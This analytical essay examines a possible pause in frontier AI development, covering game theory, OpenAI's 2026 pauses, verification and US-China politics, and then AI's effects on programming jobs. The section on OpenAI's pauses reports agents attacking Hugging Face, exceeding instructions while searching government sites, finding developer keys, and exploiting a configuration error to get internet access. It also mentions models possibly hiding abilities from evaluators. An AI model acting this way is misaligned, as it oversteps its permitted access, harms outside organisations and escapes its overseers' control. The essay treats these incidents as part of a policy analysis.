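Loss and compute are poor measures of a model's ability to do professional work. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet in those three years coding models went from suggesting short passages of code to working on software largely by themselves. A limit set at GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted most of that change. Tests of dangerous abilities aren't meant to measure professional work, since a model can be excellent at preparing tax returns without being able to help a terrorist.

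Indices and task-based tests come closer, but their results for programming conflict. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index but trailed on its software index. By METR's measure, the best models can complete tasks that take a person a week, yet the leading setup failed most of its attempts on Specific Labs' private business code. A legislator who wanted to stop at "able to do professional work" could cite one of these results to argue that models passed that level some time ago, and another to argue that they have not reached it.

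The required reliability also makes a big difference. METR's time horizon uses a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a programmer. If errors were independent, a model that gets each task right 90% of the time would finish a ten-task project without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Whether that counts as doing professional work depends on how much it costs to find and fix the mistakes, which varies by profession.

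Professional ability also depends on the software around the model. Raschka distinguishes the knowledge a model gains in pretraining from the "harness", the software that lets it apply that knowledge. After a stop, companies could keep improving the harness, so the same model might later be able to do jobs it couldn't do when the stop began.

A stop could be set without defining professional work if people decided once that today's models are good enough, as Ralston has, and forbade anything stronger than a named existing model. They would still need a way to measure "stronger". The safest choice would be to use several measures, so that a new model would break the rule if it had a lower loss per character, used more training compute or scored higher on a general index than the named model. With GPT-4o as the named model, the loss limit would have caught GPT-4.5 and the index would have caught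 o1. The rule would also block some harmless models, such as one that used more training compute to reach the same ability. Coding agents would still improve through better tools, though probably more slowly than they do now.

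## Would a stop hold if rivals carried on?

A developer that stops at an agreed level will lose ground to any rival that doesn't. People who think a stop is hopeless often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Whether AI development fits this description depends on how dangerous the decision-makers think it is.

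### Payoffs for two developers

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced and each must choose whether to stop. Let *D* be the harm each expects to suffer if only one of them carries on, minus any benefits they would share. If both carry on, the harm rises to 1.5*D*, because the second developer adds less danger than the first. Being ahead adds 4 to a developer's payoff and being behind subtracts 4. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

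| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −4 − *D*, 4 − *D* |
| A carries on | 4 − *D*, −4 − *D* | −1.5*D*, −1.5*D* |

When *D* is 2, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 2 by carrying on and 0 by stopping. If B carries on, A gets −3 by carrying on and −6 by stopping. A therefore carries on in either case, and B does the same for the same reason. Both end up with −3, when each could have had 0 if both had stopped.

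Now let *D* be 6. If B stops, A gets −2 by carrying on, so it would rather stop too. If B carries on, A gets −9 by carrying on and −10 by stopping, so it carries on. Each side's best choice is to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt.

| Expected harm (*D*) | Type of game | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Carry on |
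| Between 4 and 8 | Assurance game | Do what B does |
| Above 8 | No dilemma | Stop, even alone |

In the assurance game, A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is at least 8/*D* − 1. This threshold is 60% when *D* is 5, 33% when it is 6 and 14% when it is 7. So the more dangerous both sides think the technology is, the less they need to trust each other. Carlsmith's example of two countries deciding whether to rush is also an assurance game.

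The two sides may disagree about the danger. If A thinks *D* is 6 and B thinks it is 2, B will carry on whatever A does. A, knowing this, will carry on too, even though it would have stopped if B had. A fine worth more than 3 would make stopping B's best choice either way, even if B still thought *D* was 2. Governments can impose such a fine on companies, but nobody is in a position to impose one on the United States or China.

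How often the two sides choose also matters. With a *D* of 2, a developer that breaks an agreement gains 2 in the first round and then loses 3 in every later round, once the other side has responded. Even a developer that cares half as much about each round as the one before would lose overall by cheating. This supports limits that the parties check and renew often. The argument fails if a single round's lead could be decisive, as people who expect runaway self-improvement fear.

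### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some of its frontier work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. The first halt followed the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then restarted this work piece by piece as staff secured it.

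OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

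The September halt was shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

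OpenAI later said it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, and barred internet access during frontier training (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, KSL).

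These episodes show that a company will sometimes pause even if its rivals don't, probably partly because some of the harm falls on the company itself. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company that has to do this risks lawsuits and lost customers whatever Anthropic does. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led the company to close its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers. If chips can be moved from training to serving customers, a company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training than it seems to.

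None of this would be enough to keep a company in an open-ended stop. OpenAI knew what it had to fix, and fixing it took weeks. A company that stopped alone, with no repair to finish, would fall further behind every month, and its investors and best researchers could leave for competitors.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company has stopped. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, late November 2026) reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe,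 and that the company may slow down or hold back. A rival that looked only at public releases could mistake a delayed release for a halt in training, or the reverse.

### Agreements between companies

Sam Altman has talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that focusing more on safety would have a downside but thought it was worth it to keep people confident in American developers. An agreement would remove his main reason for hurrying if rivals kept to it.

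Such an agreement is legally risky. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products is an obvious target. Competition law is meant to keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma, because customers usually benefit when a cartel breaks down. If frontier AI is dangerous enough, the public would benefit from the companies' cooperation instead, but a court would not have to accept that defence. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

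A company may lawfully slow down on its own. Competitors can often agree on safety standards too, because a standard for testing or security does not directly limit what they sell. But a shared ceiling on capability is much closer to a limit on output. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to exempt such agreements from antitrust law or, better, to impose the ceiling itself, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

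The White House has chosen voluntary commitments, and on 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these steps limits model capability, but a future limit would need auditors already familiar with the companies, and the accord could help train them.

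A voluntary ceiling would be more likely to fail with each additional company it had to cover. If each of the six had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would keep theirs would be 53%. In practice the problem would be worse because their decisions would not be independent, and one defection would give the other five a reason to follow.

### What Amodei's three steps could verify

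Amodei proposes building up pacing in three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. A stop would need the same mechanisms as pacing, because both require each developer to know what the others are training.

Amodei would begin with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The team would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others, and Amodei wants governments to require it of every frontier company.

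Evaluators inside a company could learn things that its products don't reveal to outsiders, such as whether a training run had started and what its loss curve looked like. They could also test unreleased models and confirm that staff had observed a waiting period. Reuters reported that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so outside experts with access can find faults that a company has missed. But evaluators at Anthropic can't see what Google is training, and they can't prove that a model isn't hiding an ability during their tests.

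In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic would be independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose large fines, whereas an evaluator would be at Anthropic as a guest. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the people beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

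This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators whom the company can dismiss. It is weaker against Amodei's full proposal, because he wants governments to make the access compulsory. A law could also require companies to pay into a common fund, with a regulator choosing and paying the evaluators. Even then, someone would need the power to halt the training run if an evaluator found a breach.

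The next step in Amodei's plan is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Evaluators in every company could confirm to each company that the others were keeping to the limits, without revealing anyone's training methods. In the payoff table, this would raise A's estimate of the chance that B will stop. The agreement would not cover companies in other countries, or a new company founded by researchers who disliked the limits.

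The last step is for the United States and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but they would find it much harder to detect better algorithms, which are Carlsmith's main worry. They might therefore be able to verify a limit on computing power fairly well, but a limit on capability only partly.

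A response published by the Toda Peace Institute agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger but finds his coalition too narrow. It recommends a United Nations process on verification before the next big leap in capability, drawing on arms control to design checks that work between rivals with little trust. An authority with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Arms control shows that enemies can verify some limits, but it offers little help with Carlsmith's worry about exposing developers' secrets, because inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build better ones.

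Governments are still far from any of this. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

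### The United States and China

The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. The gap gives a rough idea of what the United States could achieve by stopping on its own. Suppose it is six months. If American companies stopped today and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would reach today's American level in six months and then pass it. Each level of capability beyond that would arrive about six months later than it otherwise would have.

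The real delay could be longer. Followers save time by copying leaders' published methods and training on their models' answers, and once they caught up they would have nobody to copy. They also have fewer chips. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. Judging by Carlsmith's figures, a group far behind in computing power would need years rather than months to catch up. The Americans' total lead is also larger than their lead in public models if their internal models are as strong as Axios reports, but a thief who copied one of those models could close the gap immediately.

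Open weights would also undermine the stop inside the United States. Once a Chinese company published a model above the ceiling, American employers could download it and run it on their own machines. The government would have to ban using such models as well as building them, and a ban on use would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the software.

President Trump has refused to slow down because he wants to keep the American lead. According to Condon, he told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was "leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way". He also thinks fears of AI are overblown. In the payoff table, he sees a low *D* and a large prize for being ahead, so carrying on is the natural choice, and persuading him that China would stop too might not change his mind.

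Officials in Beijing called the proposals to slow down "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar feature with the same name as the AI employees' statement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. The charge has some basis. Amodei warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead. The Decoder, a technology news site, had already seen "Cold War logic" in an essay he published in June, in which he imagined an alliance of democracies using supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. It is hard to persuade China to join an agreement that Americans are told will keep it behind.

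The design of the limit could help here. If every country froze its training at once, the American lead would become permanent. If staying behind lowered China's payoff in the table by 1, China would join a freeze only if it put *D* above 5, rather than above 4, the threshold for a country level with the United States. Under a ceiling on capability, Chinese companies could keep training until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear. A stop at a capability level is therefore a better offer to China than a freeze, but losing the lead would make Washington harder to persuade.

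Views in China may also be changing. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is some evidence that people in Beijing take the danger seriously.

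The two governments have made a small start. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Sharing evidence of danger might raise both governments' estimates of *D*. If both estimates became high enough, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that he expects something like this. He compares the present to the nuclear arms race, when the possible consequences eventually became so serious that rival nations had to begin talking about limits.

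### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics of pacing often point out that the companies calling for it would benefit from it. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, might welcome a respectable reason to spend less.

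Karpf makes the more careful version of this objection. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row, and plans to tell investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay going public. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan happens to benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise any part that gets in its way.

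Slowing down could still be right even if all of this is true. Whether AI agents are likely to cause a catastrophe depends on the agents, and an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Critics also have to explain OpenAI's pauses, which delayed its own research while Anthropic carried on. Ralston and Häggström want stronger limits than Amodei does, and neither runs a frontier AI company.

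Self-interest is a good reason to be careful about who designs the limits. A leading company gains most from rules that preserve the current ranking, such as an equal slowdown or audits that small competitors can't afford, and least from a fixed ceiling, which lets competitors catch up. Anthropic's preference for pacing over a stop is therefore consistent with both its stated views and its commercial interests, and outsiders can't separate the two. Karpf concludes that government should set and enforce the rules, not that the companies should go faster.

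Mike Cannon-Brookes, the chief executive of Atlassian, thinks countries will keep competing whatever any one firm does, according to The News International's *Atlassian's CEO says AI can't be paused* (2026). "We cannot control that," he said, though he allowed that he might be too pragmatic. Atlassian, which makes tools for planning and tracking software projects, does not intend to slow down. Like other software companies that buy AI, it has interests of its own. In March it had laid off about 1,600 people, a tenth of its workforce, saying the savings would help pay for investment in AI and enterprise sales.

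Cannon-Brookes is right that Atlassian can't change the outcome by holding back, but a stop on training would not require it to. Atlassian and its competitors could keep building existing models into their products. Atlassian would, however, lose the better models it may be counting on, since he says customers are paying for "the software we will build". A firm that has already cut staff to invest in future software has a strong reason to oppose a stop, even one that every AI developer in the world had agreed to keep.

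## When does cheaper coding mean fewer programmers?

Atlassian has cut a tenth of its staff, yet its chief executive expects to sell customers a lot of new software. Cheaper coding can both reduce and increase demand for programmers. Each product takes fewer hours to build, but if prices fall as a result, customers buy more software. The net effect depends on how many hours AI saves, whether prices fall, and how much more customers buy if they do.

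### From hours saved to jobs

Suppose a developer spends 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part 50% faster. On a 100-hour project, the coding now takes 26.7 hours (40/1.5) instead of 40, and the other 60 hours stay the same. The whole project takes 86.7 hours, about 13% less time than before.

Suppose also that labour is the only cost of making software, wages don't change, and competition forces companies to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by 13% too. Let *h* be the hours per unit of software, as a fraction of what they were, and let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment, as a fraction of what it was, is

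*h* × *h*⁻ᵋ = *h*¹⁻ᵋ

The first *h* is the work needed for each unit, and *h*⁻ᵋ is the number of units customers buy. With *h* at 0.867, employment falls by 7% if the elasticity ε is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 7% if it is 1.5.

Companies may keep part of the saving as profit. If they keep half, the price falls by only 6.7%, but each project still needs 13% fewer hours. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 2.1 to keep employment steady. Companies can also lose some of the gain internally, for example if colleagues spend half of the saved hours checking the extra code.

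| Elasticity of demand | Whole saving reaches customers | Companies keep half the saving | Checking uses up half the saved hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7% | −10% | −3% |
| 1 | 0% | −7% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +7% | −4% | +4% |
| 2 | +15% | −1% | +7% |

Extra checking makes the change in employment smaller, whichever direction it goes. When companies keep the savings, programmers do worse at every elasticity. This matters less for programmers who work in-house at firms that don't sell software. A bank that builds its own software, for example, gets the whole saving and can respond to the lower cost directly. Most programmers work in-house at such firms, according to the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

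The 40% figure is also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of earlier studies in which coding took from 9% to 61% of developers' time. The same 50% speed-up would save 3% of all hours at the low end and 20% at the high end.

### Cotton cloth and the changing elasticity

American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. By then, higher productivity meant fewer workers. American makers of broadwoven fabric employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of this decline, especially after the mid-1990s. Steel and cars followed the same pattern, with elasticities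 falling from well above 1 to below 0.2.

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others, such as a first set of clothes more than curtains. While cloth is expensive, most uses cost more than they are worth, so each price cut makes many new ones worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap, people already have nearly all they want.

In one simple version of his model, the values of these uses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum *b*. The elasticity at a price *p* is then *p*/(*b* − *p*), and employment rises and then falls as productivity lowers the price.

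| Price (share of maximum value) | Elasticity of demand | Employment (share of its peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 36% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 84% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 36% |

Suppose the price starts at 60% of the maximum, where the elasticity is 1.5. A 13% price cut raises employment by 4%, but halving the price reduces employment by 12.5%. A modest improvement in tools can therefore add jobs in the same market where a large one removes them, so an elasticity measured at today's price is a poor guide to what much better tools would do.

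Bessen (2026) thinks software is still at the stage where higher productivity leads to more jobs. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, he reports that output per developer in the United States grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers. He calls the figures since 2022 only suggestive because they cover so few years.

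They also can't show how much of the growth came from lower prices. If prices fell in step with a 6% yearly rise in productivity, and lower prices caused all of the 9.3% growth in purchases, the elasticity would be about 1.5. But customers' incomes and needs were growing too. If customers would have bought 4% more software each year at unchanged prices, the elasticity would be about 0.85. Faster coding would then be reducing jobs even while the total number was rising.

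### How much extra code becomes finished software

Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They bundle commits into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main code. The team then packages many changes into a release for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

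Commits rose by 40% when developers used tools that complete code as they type, by 140% once they also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% once they added agents that work alone. Lines of code rose far more than commits did, and releases rose far less.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
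| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the same weak-links argument that Jones applies to the whole economy. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If 1% more code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, and people put no extra effort into that stage, Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive tasks implies that even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

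But a programmer who no longer writes code can spend those hours reviewing and testing. In the 100-hour project, infinitely fast coding would raise output per developer by 67% if hours could move freely between tasks. The true limit depends on whether the people with spare hours understand the system well enough to check it.

Releases are a crude measure because one can contain a single fix or a year's work, and GitHub's public data leave out most internal business software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill much of that gap with data from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events, such as code changes, assigned tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

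The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change at firms that had not yet adopted. This isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without it. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because the time firms spend on legal approval, security checks and small trials varies widely, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firms are growing.

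After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton also counted finished work, meaning tasks whose code was in use and larger projects that teams had completed. Neither count rose significantly, and for agents they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks had not become bigger either, judging by a machine-learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer. Extra work in code review seems to have offset the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

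Employment did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The result for engineers is therefore consistent even with the 13.3% fall in the worked example where customers buy no extra software. The comparison could also miss losses elsewhere, because a firm that uses AI to win customers from its rivals may keep all its engineers while the rivals dismiss theirs.

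### One company's way around code review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Developers' own use of AI accounted for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest came from a rise across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it.

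The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. A company that mostly maintains old systems may not save many hours of work.

The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but it had only half as many reviewers again, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

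| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Teams did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but teams may not soon undo code that has a security flaw or becomes hard to maintain. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, since it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had a lot of new code.

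Spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs an employer $12,000 a month, a tool bill of $856 would use up nearly half of the cost saving in the worked example. The price could then fall by only 7%, and employment would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 1.9. Developers at this company probably saved more hours than those in the example, but the tool's cost still limits how much faster coding can lower software prices.

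The three studies suggest that AI's effect on the number of programmers up to early 2026 was probably much smaller than the growth in code implies. If output per developer rose by 12%, the most that Chen and Stratton's data allow, and prices fell in step, employment would fall by about 6% with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 6% with an elasticity of 1.5. A 30% rise in output per developer, as in releases, would give a 12% fall or a 14% rise. Someone who mistakenly treated the 180% rise in commits as a rise in output would predict a 40% fall or a 67% rise.

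### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering it by testing, integrating and maintaining it. Developers also have to answer for the result. AI has shrunk the middle layer but left the other two largely unchanged. Narayanan said in a July talk that the middle was only ever about a third of the job (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI and the ‘skinny hamburger, fat bun’ problem*). He thinks the outer layers may even be growing, because automated coding makes it easier to start projects and harder to keep up with choosing and checking them.

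Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to make much difference. Deciding what to build means understanding users, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. When AI can make a particular decision well, every competitor can use it too, so the decision no longer gives a company an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They also think today's AI is so unreliable that shipping important code nobody has fully tested or understood would threaten a company's survival. Even if AI became reliable, societies could use laws and professional norms to keep people accountable.

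Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demand for software to be highly elastic. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and they see no sign of a limit. Demirer and colleagues found a possible limit for consumer apps. Developers launched more apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces studied. Either the extra apps were poor or people need more time to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could take over. This is plausible, but it means the elasticity could be above 1 for business software and below 1 for consumer apps.

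Teams can also make very large gains despite a bottleneck. George Leimer, Yahoo Finance's product chief, told Lichtenberg that delivery is now the main bottleneck, because people still have to review the work and check it for security risks. Yet his team had released more than 100 new features in about two months, and planning cycles that used to last two weeks now last a day.

### Could more capable models remove the bottlenecks?

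Accountability is a weaker protection for jobs than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A law can require someone to answer for a piece of software, but one person could answer for the work of fifty agents. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting, but that operator does work that once took many labourers. They also argue that decisions move upward, though harder decisions might be more valuable and still take fewer hours.

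Some developers' code is already getting less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes "factories" at OpenAI and the software company StrongDM in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

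A skipped review may still have been needed. In the survey for *Level Up!*, developers who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Demirer and colleagues think the constraint could loosen if models write code that needs less checking or take over more of the later stages. In their model, this depends on how much AI output a person can approve in an hour, and if that amount grows without limit, the stage no longer needs people.

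The evidence so far comes from weaker models than today's. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three major Claude releases, but few non-users were left for comparison, and the study could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks that models can complete has more than quadrupled since then. But METR's staff found none of the models' ideas for new evaluations useful, which suggests that deciding what to build may take longer to automate than checking code.

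Bessen's framework applies only while software needs some human labour. If it needed none, demand for software would create no jobs for programmers, however elastic that demand was. He found that such complete replacement was rare in the past. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations entirely.

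Programming employment could fall well before that. Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 40 hours of coding, 30 of reviewing and testing, and 30 of deciding what to build. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 hours. If it also makes reviewing and testing ten times faster, the project takes 37. People still make all the decisions about what to build in both cases. On the simple demand curve from Bessen's model, with the price again starting at 60% of the maximum, employment falls by 1% in the first case and 28% in the second.

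## Has AI reduced the number of software jobs?

The number of people who write code for a living in the United States was still growing at the start of 2026, but much more slowly than before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI probably caused part of the slowdown. It is hard to say how much, because interest rates, tax rules and the end of the pandemic boom all affected software companies at about the same time. Most careful studies also use data from before coding agents spread widely.

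### Counting coders

The most thorough count is in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. They used the government's monthly survey of households. A Department of Labor database rates the importance of programming in each occupation from 1 to 5, and they counted occupations that scored above 2.76 as coding jobs. The resulting ten groups include software developers, web developers, database administrators and some physicists. Together they made up 3.7% of American employment in 2022, or about 5.8 million people.

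The database has no programming score for software developers, the largest group, and its list of their tasks barely mentions code. Crane and Soto gave developers a score of 4 after analysing how they had described their duties to the Census Bureau. Leaving developers out did not change the main result.

Some industries that employ many coders slowed after 2022 for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. To allow for this, Crane and Soto built a comparison path, which shows how coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. The path's growth each month is

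*s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

where *s* is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and *g* is the growth in that industry's other jobs. Suppose 60% of coders work for software companies and 40% for banks. If other jobs grow by 5% at the software companies and not at all at the banks, the path rises by 3%. If the number of coders rises by only 1%, the missing 2 points are specific to coders.

| Industries | Coder growth per year before ChatGPT | Coder growth per year since | Slowdown (points) | Slowdown relative to the path (points) |
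|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Coders over 10% of staff | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Industry conditions therefore explain much of the slowdown at technology companies but none of it elsewhere. In both groups, yearly job growth slowed by about 3 percentage points more for coders than for their colleagues in other jobs.

### How employment can grow and still fall short

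If the number of coders starts at 5.8 million and grows by 1% a year, it reaches almost 6.0 million after three years. At 4% a year, it would reach about 6.5 million. This difference of roughly 550,000 can arise without anyone losing a job if companies create fewer new ones.

Crane and Soto's own rough estimate is 500,000. They do not conclude that AI has eliminated that many jobs from the economy, since most people who would have become coders found other work, and some may use their coding skills there. Average pay for coders also shows no break from its trend in 2022.

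Something similar happened to bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their work, but the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980 because banks opened more branches. If tellers had kept their share of bank jobs, their number would have grown greatly.

The estimate for coders has some weaknesses. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders about 25% larger or smaller, most estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also unclear. On their chart, the gap widens substantially only in mid-2024, which would fit companies gradually learning to use AI. But a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that the June 2022 change reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

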